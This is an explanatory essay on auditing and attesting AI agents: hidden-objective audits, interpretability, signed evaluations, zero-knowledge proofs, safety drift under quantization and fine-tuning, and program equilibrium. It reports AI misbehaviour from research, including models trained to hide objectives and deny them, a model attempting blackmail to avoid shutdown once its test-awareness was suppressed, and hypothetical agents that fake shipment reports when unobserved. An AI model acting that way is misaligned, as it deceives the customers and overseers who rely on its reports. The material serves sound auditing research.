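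- In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation and let the network continue. The tiny network from earlier gives 19 for *x* = 2. With its first hidden unit set to zero it gives 10, so that unit contributed 9. Removing something in this way is called ablation, and adding a direction is called steering.

Only an intervention directly tests whether an activation affects the output.

### Several goals behind one record

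The buyer wants an auditor to look inside the agent and report what it is trying to achieve. Suppose the agent has honored all 29 of its mock deals. At least four goals could explain this record.

| Goal | In the mock deals | The customer will never order again | The customer has paid and the warehouse is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep agreements | Ships | Ships | Refunds the payment |
| Earn the supplier as much as possible | Ships, to win repeat orders | Keeps the money | Delays the refund |
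| Satisfy whoever checks the deal | Ships | Ships if somebody will check | Reports a shipment if nobody will check |
| Close orders quickly | Ships | Ships | Closes the order without a refund |

Another thousand mock deals of the same kind would not distinguish these goals. The tester can add the situations in the last two columns, but other goals will lead to the same behavior there and different behavior elsewhere. It is also hard to convince an agent that recognizes tests that nobody is checking. *Returning to ARC* describes the same problem in more capable systems. One model might seek only a high score, while another might seek the widest possible deployment to pursue a long-term aim. Both would do whatever makes them look aligned in an evaluation.

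An auditor could reasonably claim to know the agent's goal if their description of it correctly predicts the agent's choices in cases where the candidate goals would lead to different ones. The evidence would be stronger if the auditor also found something inside the network that represents the goal and showed that changing it changes those choices. But the agent may have no single goal, only a collection of habits that happen to fit the mock deals, in which case there is no such representation to find.

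### Audits with a known answer

To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask people who don't know the objective to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the automated graders in its training had certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide this aim from users. Some auditing teams could only question the model, while others could also look inside it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show what each tool contributed, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

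Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and trained 56 models for it to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behavior with sample conversations for some models and with 40,000 invented documents describing it for others. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of good evasions, and the stronger one also penalized confessions.

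The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten suspected behaviors, and an attempt succeeded if another language model judged one of them correct. The investigator made 16 attempts for each model and tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools involved no interpretability:

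- Text completion, in which the model continues plain text without any chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, raised it to 51.6%.

In all three cases, a second language model supplied varied inputs. When the investigator had to produce its own inputs, the tools did no better than chat.

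How much the interpretability tools helped depended on how the target model had learned its behavior. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment method, the five tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment method, the rate stayed around 34%. With the stronger concealment method, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered the model toward honesty, lowered the success rate across all models to 22.3% because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

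The tools sometimes made a large difference in a single case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with prefilling. The autoencoder helped by pointing the investigator toward the right subject. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the investigator didn't work out what they meant.

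These results give the buyer a reason to want the weights even if nobody can interpret them. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all require control over the exact text that enters the network. A customer of the supplier's agent lacks this control because the chat template puts whatever the customer writes in the user turn. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can use all three methods.

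The success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse an honest model, because all 56 models had a hidden behavior and the investigator always had to name ten suspects. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included honest models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, and a person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. With so few models, the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37% and a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

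Suppose the buyer puts the chance of a harmful hidden objective at 5%, and an auditor finds none. If the auditor never accuses an honest model and detects such objectives 58% of the time, the chance falls to about 2.2%. The investigator's average success rate was 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment method, and at that rate the chance falls only to 3.9%. Both chances are low enough for the original deal, but a deal in which the buyer would lose 9,990 from a betrayal requires a chance below 0.1%.

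### Words the model hasn't written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports one of the strongest interpretability results so far. Its three-step method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a list of words the model is disposed to write, whether or not it ever writes them.

1. Take the activation *h* at some layer and calculate how a tiny change in it would change the network's final values, at the current token and every later one. The table of these rates of change is a matrix called the Jacobian.
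2. Average the matrix over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives a matrix *J* for that layer. The average keeps the effects that *h* tends to have in general and drops those peculiar to one text.
3. Multiply *h* by *J*, and apply the network's own last step, which turns final values into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated office where the model worked as an email assistant. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before it had written anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

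The researchers then ablated the directions for more than two dozen words of the second kind. The model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), compared with none of 180 without the ablation. A tester who relied on the runs without ablation would have put the rate of blackmail in these scenarios below 1.7%, but those runs were free of blackmail partly because the model recognized that it was in a test.

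The 7% does not predict behavior in real use, though, because an ablated network computes a different function from the one the hash identifies, and a real customer can't switch off the model's suspicions so precisely. In the other 167 runs, the model still declined, usually on ethical grounds.

In a second experiment, closer to what the buyer needs, Gurnee and colleagues examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective of pleasing its graders. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 in its readouts even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and they never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. An auditor could therefore find signs of the objective without first finding a situation in which the model acts on it.

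An auditor of the supplier's agent, however, wouldn't know which words to look for, as the researchers did. An empty readout is also weak evidence against misalignment, because the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the activations the lens can read, and they suggest that a sufficiently practiced behavior might bypass those activations.

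Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether reading activations helps to predict what a model will do when the circumstances change. They collected unexpected behaviors, such as odd coding mistakes, and measured how often each occurred before and after edits to the prompt. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activations in ordinary language. None of these three tools improved the predictions.

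The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never how that part caused the behavior. The result doesn't cover the Jacobian lens, and Karvonen and colleagues note that more sophisticated behavior, such as deceiving a grader, might be easier to read from activations than a coding mistake. For now, they treat causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence. This matters for the supplier's agent because the four goals in the table differ only in what the agent would do if the circumstances changed.

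### From understanding to proof

The verification tools in the annual competition calculate ranges without using an explanation of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out how a network solves its task, then used that explanation to shorten the proof of its performance. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time.

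Reading the weights showed how the network outputs the largest number in its input. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest number dominates, and the network then copies whatever it attends to.

The longest proof uses none of this and consists of running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats the attending and the copying separately takes 2²⁵, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. An even shorter proof takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this trade-off as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation gives a higher guarantee from a shorter proof.

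The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small parts of the network, and a proof has to cover the case where their effects combine in the worst possible way. Suppose each of 60 layers contains an unexplained part that can shift the gap between "ship" and "keep" by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they typically add up to about 0.8. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 6, so it can't guarantee "ship" even when "ship" is ahead by 2. Gross and colleagues identify such compounding errors as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

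The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. A network with 95.3% accuracy could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an opponent could choose one of those.

ARC tries to estimate, rather than prove, how a network will perform by calculating from its structure, without running it on examples. By ARC's standard, full understanding requires an explanation that leaves little to coincidence. ARC adds up, in bits, the surprise in the facts that the explanation depends on and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. The total should not exceed the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For a network with 10 parameters, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible amount of selection for its training.

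The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC has not managed to explain it fully. Gemma 4 31B is about a billion times the size of the 32-parameter network.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests an algorithm on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units. The algorithm estimates their average output from the weights alone, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that equally accurate sampling would need. With about as much arithmetic as 3,000 test runs, it could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-300,000 event to within 30%. A buyer facing a loss of 9,990 would want a similar estimate of the probability of betrayal. But an untrained network has no learned behavior to audit, and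 ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes early attempts on language models with one to four layers.

### Whether anyone can certify the absence of deception

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. He argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that researchers can find evidence of deception, but that proving there is none would be extremely hard. An auditor who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model, or 99.99%, would be enough. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

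One reader replied that somebody who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another agreed in principle, but objected that explanations so far account for at most roughly 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Many pieces that make sense individually could also do something unexpected together.

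The missing 0.1% would also be large. In Gemma 4 31B, it would be 31 million weights, enough for more than 400 adapters of the size described earlier.

*Returning to ARC* defends the ambitious vision with two claims. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume about their own puzzles. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, so if training can find a complicated behavior, a similar search could find its explanation. If both claims are true, an auditor could predict, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. According to the essay, the second claim is less likely than not to be true, and ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

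The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what future research can achieve. Neither claims that anyone can certify a model like Gemma today, and the theorems on undetectable triggers show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some specially built networks can't be certified. The buyer can learn more from an audit that finds something than from one that finds nothing. If "fraud" tops the readout whenever a customer pays, the buyer can reject the model even without knowing exactly what the readout means.

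### Attaching a finding to the model in use

A finding from inside a network applies to one set of weights and may no longer hold after further training, even if the model keeps its name. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of a model at different stages of training, using 40 ordinary coding requests. In the first version, words such as "fake" and "secretly" rarely appeared in the readouts at the start of a reply. They became common after training on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, and more common after training on the tasks themselves. Safety training then made them less common but did not eliminate them. A customer of the third version would have learned nothing useful from an audit of the first, which has a different hash.

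If the buyer will never see the weights, an auditor with access can publish the readouts with the hash of the weights file. A second auditor can repeat the work, because the same weights and texts give the same activations apart from rounding. The buyer still has to trust the auditors, though signed results might replace some of that trust.

The auditor also has to record the adapter and the system prompt, which the hash of the main file doesn't cover. Sheshadri and colleagues put their hidden behaviors into adapters, so a supplier could load one alongside an unaltered copy of Llama 3.3 70B, and every honest audit of Llama would still seem to apply. Some of the models were trained on documents about an invented assistant called PRISM-4, and they show the hidden behavior when the prompt identifies them as PRISM-4. An auditor who examined the same weights and adapter without that prompt might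 have missed the behavior.

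## Carrying audit evidence over to a deployed model

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and publishes a good result together with the hash of the weights. In May, a supplier's agent presents the same hash to the buyer. The buyer would like to argue as follows:

1. The model with hash *h* passed audit *A*.
2. The supplier's system runs the model with hash *h*.
3. Therefore, the result of *A* holds for the supplier's system.

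Attestation can establish the second line, but the third line also needs the five conditions below.

| Condition | What a hash can secure | What the buyer has to learn some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | All of it, with attestation | Nothing, if the hardware is sound |
| Same configuration | Prompt, settings, tools and filters, if the auditor and the supplier both hash a manifest | What memory, web pages and outside services contain |
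| Comparable inputs | Which test questions the auditor used | Whether those questions resemble the buyer's deals |
| Competent and honest testing | Which test program ran, if trusted hardware signs the result | Whether the program measures the right thing |
| No relevant change since | That the files are still the same | Whether somebody has since found a new way to attack the model |

Configuration is on the list because Gringras found that a scaffold alone can lower a model's safety score by several points. Xu and colleagues give an example of inputs that only look comparable. They told agents to compare all three available programs before running one. When the harmful code was in a program's main file, the agents stopped choosing that program. When the code could also be in files that the program imports, the instruction only lowered the failure rate from 15.7% to 4.2%. An audit that used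 only the simpler programs would have found no failures.

To see how much the hash contributes, suppose the buyer is 95% sure of each condition, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the agent honors 96% of its deals when they all hold and 70% otherwise, *p* is about 0.901 and the trade is worth only 0.12 on average. A matching manifest can make the buyer nearly certain of the weights and the configuration. The chance that all five hold then rises to 0.95³, or about 86%, *p* rises to 0.923, and the trade is worth 2.3 on average. Comparing files can't reduce the remaining doubt, which is about the test and the circumstances.

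### Signing the audit and each answer

An audit result usually reaches the buyer as a published report, so the buyer has to take the auditor's word for the first line of the argument. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits so that trusted hardware signs the result instead. They assume that the provider won't show its weights to the auditor, and that the auditor won't show its test questions to the provider, which might train on them. Both therefore upload their files, encrypted, to an enclave on this hardware that neither can look into.

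1. *Preparing a smaller copy.* The provider checks an enclave's attestation and uploads its model *M*. The enclave decrypts *M*, quantizes it to make a smaller copy *M*′, and hashes both. It publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes, returns the encrypted copy to the provider and shuts down. A provider whose full model fits into the enclave can skip this stage.
2. *Running the audit.* A fresh enclave receives *M*′ from the provider and the test program and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the measurements. The output is a single aggregated result *R*, such as an accuracy. The enclave publishes a signed statement that ties *R* to the hash of the model and the hash of the audit, and then shuts down.
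3. *Answering customers.* Another enclave downloads the statements from the public log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads its model, and the enclave stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statements. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that names the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and *R*.

The customer can keep the last statement and later use it to show a regulator that an audited model gave a bad answer. Each session runs in a new enclave with empty memory, so nothing an earlier customer wrote can affect the answer.

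The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in it, quantized to four bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries and toxic requests. For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | No enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
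|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the 7.5-point gap between 51.4% and 58.9% to lower precision and a different limit on text length. The enclave probably doesn't explain the gap, because the same quantized model scored about the same without one. A customer of the 16-bit model who relied on the signed score would have underestimated the model's accuracy.

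Per token, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, and running them in an enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2. Many audits would still be affordable. If a mock deal takes 4,096 tokens, the 2,995 clean trials that the buyer needs when a betrayal costs 9,990 would cost about $710 in this enclave and take 77 days on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. *Attestable Audit*, a later and separate proposal, assumes such GPUs. An open-source server hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the attestation. A certificate links that hash to benchmark scores, such as those for resistance to hostile instructions.

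Neither scheme signs everything the buyer needs signed. In Attestable Audits, the statement with each answer covers the prompt, but the supplier can change the model's instructions between the audit and the deal. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes part of this gap with a signature that ties each output to the system prompt as well as to the inputs and the weights. Its hash of the weights also covers the adapter.

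The signature on *R* also shows only that a particular test program produced it. If the auditor keeps the questions secret, the buyer can't judge whether they resemble a purchase of 400 units and has to rely on a regulator who has seen them. The enclave will sign the result even if the test was careless or the model recognized it as a test.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A provider can also prove its test results mathematically, so that the buyer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues demonstrated this for several kinds of small model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The provider translates the network into a list of arithmetic constraints. For each test question, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that weights with the hash *H*(*w*) give the stated answer. It can publish the proofs together so that anybody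 can compute the score, or add another proof that covers only the score and hides the individual answers.

The buyer then needs to know that the same weights produced the answer it received. The provider can answer immediately and prove this later, and it doesn't have to do so for every answer. If customers challenge answers at random, a provider that uses a different model for one answer in ten has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 challenges. As South and colleagues point out, a successful challenge guarantees only the answer it covers. If the buyer has already paid, the proof may come too late to help.

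The time and storage needed for proofs limited their system to very small models. Proving one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Other systems could handle much larger models but were still far too slow for a service. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

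The cost has since fallen a great deal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. At these rates, proofs for 2,995 mock deals would cost about $190 and take a little over three days. The same number of tokens would cost more in the Nitro enclave, even though Sable's model is four times the size. Sable also proves that the server drew its random numbers from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the customer, so a supplier can't generate ten replies and pick the one it likes.

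These proofs have limits that matter for audits:

- Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so it suits only public models. Solberg describes another new system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and has proved inference of a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, though, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling.
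- One Sable proof takes up about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.
- Sable proves an integer version of the network, because ordinary rounding depends on the machine. On a standard set of texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original about the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions.

If the supplier serves the provable integer version of the model, the auditor has to test that version. The ordinary model computes a different function, even though both come from the same published weights, so evidence from testing it may not carry over.

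South and colleagues add that a proven result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A proof can replace trust in hardware, but it doesn't establish that the inputs are comparable or that the testing was competent.

### Checking claims before a model goes into use

A company that downloads models can check such evidence automatically. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before the company trains it further or deploys it. The model comes with signed claims about its training data, code, file format, security scans and evaluation results. Each claim includes the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can reuse one model's claims for another. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files, and then allows, blocks or quarantines the model.

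Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model in a format that can execute code as it loads. No one has signed the claims about the model, so the gate quarantines it and records what is missing. If the company has a sandbox, it can load the model there. If loading it triggers an unexpected attempt to connect to the internet, the gate blocks the model.

A buyer's agent could use a similar rule and refuse any supplier whose evaluation summary and attestation list different hashes. The proposal has no experimental results yet. Tan and colleagues also note that scanning files can't fully detect hidden triggers, and that the gate depends on how many developers sign their claims.

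### What an audit says about a quantized copy

If the supplier has quantized the audited model, the deployed model's hash no longer matches the audited model's, and the buyer has to decide how much of the audit still applies. The signed statement from the first stage of Attestable Audits proves that one model, *M*′, was derived from another, *M*. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider can therefore deploy *M* based on an audit of *M*′. The audit carries over only if the two models behave alike on whatever it measured.

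Audit results for general quality often carry over to a quantized model, but safety can change separately. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, a standard quality score rose, or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by at least 10 points. The most extreme case was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a common four-bit method. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points and its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

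Seven of the nine versions with this problem were among the 11 made with GPTQ or a related method, AWQ. None of the 16 versions in the three most precise GGUF formats had it. A company that checked only a model's quality after quantizing it would have approved all nine.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safety training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a four-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the change. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of a Llama model of the same size had refused 21 to 23 points less than the original. The two studies used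 different prompts and formats, and Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama didn't reproduce the shift toward refusal.

In Kaya's study, a four-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was less safe than the original, but only in the harder of two tests. In that test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a harmful reply and let the model continue. The share of replies that a language model judged harmful rose from 18.0% for the original to 24.2% for the copy. The increase estimated from human labels was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. A third model showed no significant shift in either test.

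To find out whether the changes came from the amount of rounding or its particular pattern, Kaya altered the original weights in other ways. Random errors of the same total size moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the shift, and scaling the errors up or down changed behavior roughly in proportion. The pattern of rounding therefore determined the direction of the change. A buyer who knows only that a copy has four bits per weight can't tell whether it is safer or less safe than the original, so somebody has to test each copy.

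A handful of prompts won't be enough to show whether a copy's overall rates have changed. Kaya's eight-bit copies gave a different judged result on 3% to 10% of prompts in the harder test, but the overall rates didn't change significantly because changes in one direction offset those in the other. For Llama's four-bit copy, 54 of the 400 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed from refusal to compliance. The net difference of 41 prompts, or 10.3 points, is evidence of a real change.

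These studies measured refusals in small models, and a model's tendency to honor deals might be more or less fragile than its refusals. Schnabl and colleagues found 12 toxic answers in 500 (2.4%) from their four-bit model and 13 (2.6%) from the 16-bit one, but a test of that size could miss much larger changes. Someone acting in bad faith can also prepare a model so that harmful behavior appears only after quantization.

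### Fine-tuned and updated models

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples for one task. A supplier might fine-tune Gemma on its product catalog. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful, and that safety scores varied surprisingly with seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup. An audit of one fine-tuned copy may therefore be weak evidence about another copy fine-tuned in almost the same way.

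The size of the effect varies widely. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take sound as input. Training on harmless recordings, chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a model's share of harmful responses rose only from 5.33% to 7.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Chance could explain a difference that small unless the test had roughly a thousand prompts or more.

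The original audit still has some value after such a change, because it gives the buyer a starting estimate. Suppose the audited model honored 96% of its deals. The buyer puts a 90% chance on the fine-tuning having left this rate unchanged and a 10% chance on its having lowered it to 70%, so *p* is 0.934. The buyer then runs ten mock deals with the new version, and the agent honors all of them. The chance that the fine-tuning did damage falls to

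0.1 × 0.70¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.70¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.96¹⁰) ≈ 0.5%,

and *p* rises to 0.959, almost the audited rate. Ten trials would have been too few for a model with no history. The shortcut works only for damage that ordinary trials can reveal, and all the numbers are invented. In practice the buyer would need to know how often fine-tuning of this kind causes such damage, and the studies above don't settle that.

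To use an old audit this way, the buyer has to know that the new model descends from the audited one. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system called AuditableLLM that records every update to a model, such as a round of fine-tuning or the deliberate removal of knowledge. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the chain of hashes. The chain shows which updates the developer recorded, but somebody still has to measure how each update changed the model's behavior.

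### A track record under a hash

Past deals are also evidence about a model. If 50 customers report that an agent with hash *h* delivered, the formula for clean trials gives a probability of 51/52, or about 98%, that it will honor the next deal. This estimate holds only if the record meets the same conditions as an audit. Fifty small orders are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a large one, and some of the customers may be the supplier trading under other names.

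Everyone who runs a copy of the same weights shares the record of those weights, whereas a human trader's record belongs to one person. The buyer can therefore pool the deals of many suppliers, as testers pool their trials. But a new supplier can also claim the record on its first day, even if its warehouse is unreliable or it feeds the agent false information, so the buyer should keep a separate record for each supplier under that supplier's signing key.

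A trivial edit to the file changes its hash, which lets a supplier escape a bad record but also forfeits a good one. Whether the supplier benefits depends on how buyers treat unknown models. Suppose complaints under the old hash lead buyers to estimate that the model honors 60% of its deals. If they assume that an unknown model honors 95%, the supplier gains customers by editing the file, and can do so again after every few betrayals. If they assume 60% or less, the supplier gains nothing from the edit, but an honest supplier with a new model can't sell anything until it has an audit, an outside guarantee or customers willing to take small risks.

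Another problem for honest suppliers is that every improvement to the weights starts a new record. A supplier with 500 good deals under one hash may put off fixing a known fault to keep that record. It could instead fix the fault, publish the chain of updates linking the old weights to the new ones, and ask buyers to carry over part of the old record after a few trials like those in the fine-tuning example. A supplier that wants to hide its past won't publish a chain, so buyers have a reason to place less trust in a model with no known ancestor.

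### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. As a rough criterion, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

Very few fine-tuned models come near this threshold. Fine-tuning a model with 31 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. If the original training took 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is more than 100,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning. Quantization involves little or no training. The copy of Llama that lost 68 points of refusal would not count as a new provider's model under this criterion. The rule determines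 who is legally responsible, so a buyer can't use it to judge how much a model's behavior has changed.

The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evidence of a model's authenticity where available, such as a secure hash for models that developers distribute as files or a web address for hosted models. The code also lets a developer forgo outside evaluation of a model that it can show to be similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Evidence can therefore carry over to a model with different weights, based on a comparison of the two. The code doesn't appear to require an evaluation result to include the hash of the weights that the evaluator tested.

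Technical standards handle files and test results separately. Under the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for signing models, a developer signs a list of the hashes of every file in a release. The signature shows who released these exact files, but the specification doesn't require test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, covers those. A report has to state which tested version, if any, was identical to the deployed one, and which versions had the full set of safeguards. If the evaluators never tested the final version, the report has to estimate how its capabilities differ. The developer gives each version a clear and consistent label, which need not be a hash.

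So none of these rules and standards seems to require that a test result be listed with the hash of the tested weights, as the buyer wants. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose would require this, but only at companies that choose to install such a gate.

Even if every evaluation report included a hash, customers of hosted models would have nothing to compare it with. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed the documentation of AI providers and found no way for an outsider to check that the model behind an API (the interface through which other programs use it) is the one in the evaluation report. Most reports name a model family or variant. Anthropic comes closest, because it has given each version a fixed identifier since Claude 4.6 and states that it evaluated the final version of Claude Opus 4.7. Customers still have to take the company's word that the identifier refers to the same weights,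 system prompt and safety filters.

OpenAI's API also returns a "system fingerprint", a string meant to identify the configuration behind a request. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that the fingerprint isn't a stable reference, even for model names that include a date. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock don't offer attested inference through their APIs, although both companies rent out enclaves. If the supplier's agent gets its answers from one of these services, the supplier can't prove which weights produced them, and the buyer's argument fails at its second line.

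## When a hash is enough for cooperation

In the cases so far, the buyer has needed to know something about the supplier's model besides its hash. Game theorists have described a program that decides whether to cooperate only by checking whether its counterpart's hash equals its own.

The program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than they could have been. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3, and each cares only about their own money. The first player's payoffs are as follows:

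| | Second player gives | Second player takes |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives | $3 | $0 |
| First player takes | $4 | $1 |

Each player gets $1 more by taking, whatever the other does, so both take and get $1 each. They could have had $3 each if both had given. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

### The exact-copy program

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. Let *U*₁(*A*, *B*) and *U*₂(*A*, *B*) be the players' expected payoffs when the first submits program *A* and the second submits *B*. The pair is a program equilibrium if, for all programs *A*′ and *B*′,

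*U*₁(*A*′, *B*) ≤ *U*₁(*A*, *B*) and *U*₂(*A*, *B*′) ≤ *U*₂(*A*, *B*),

so that neither player can gain by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz's example is a program with one rule: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot.

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets $3. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets $1 if their program defects or nothing if it cooperates, both less than $3.

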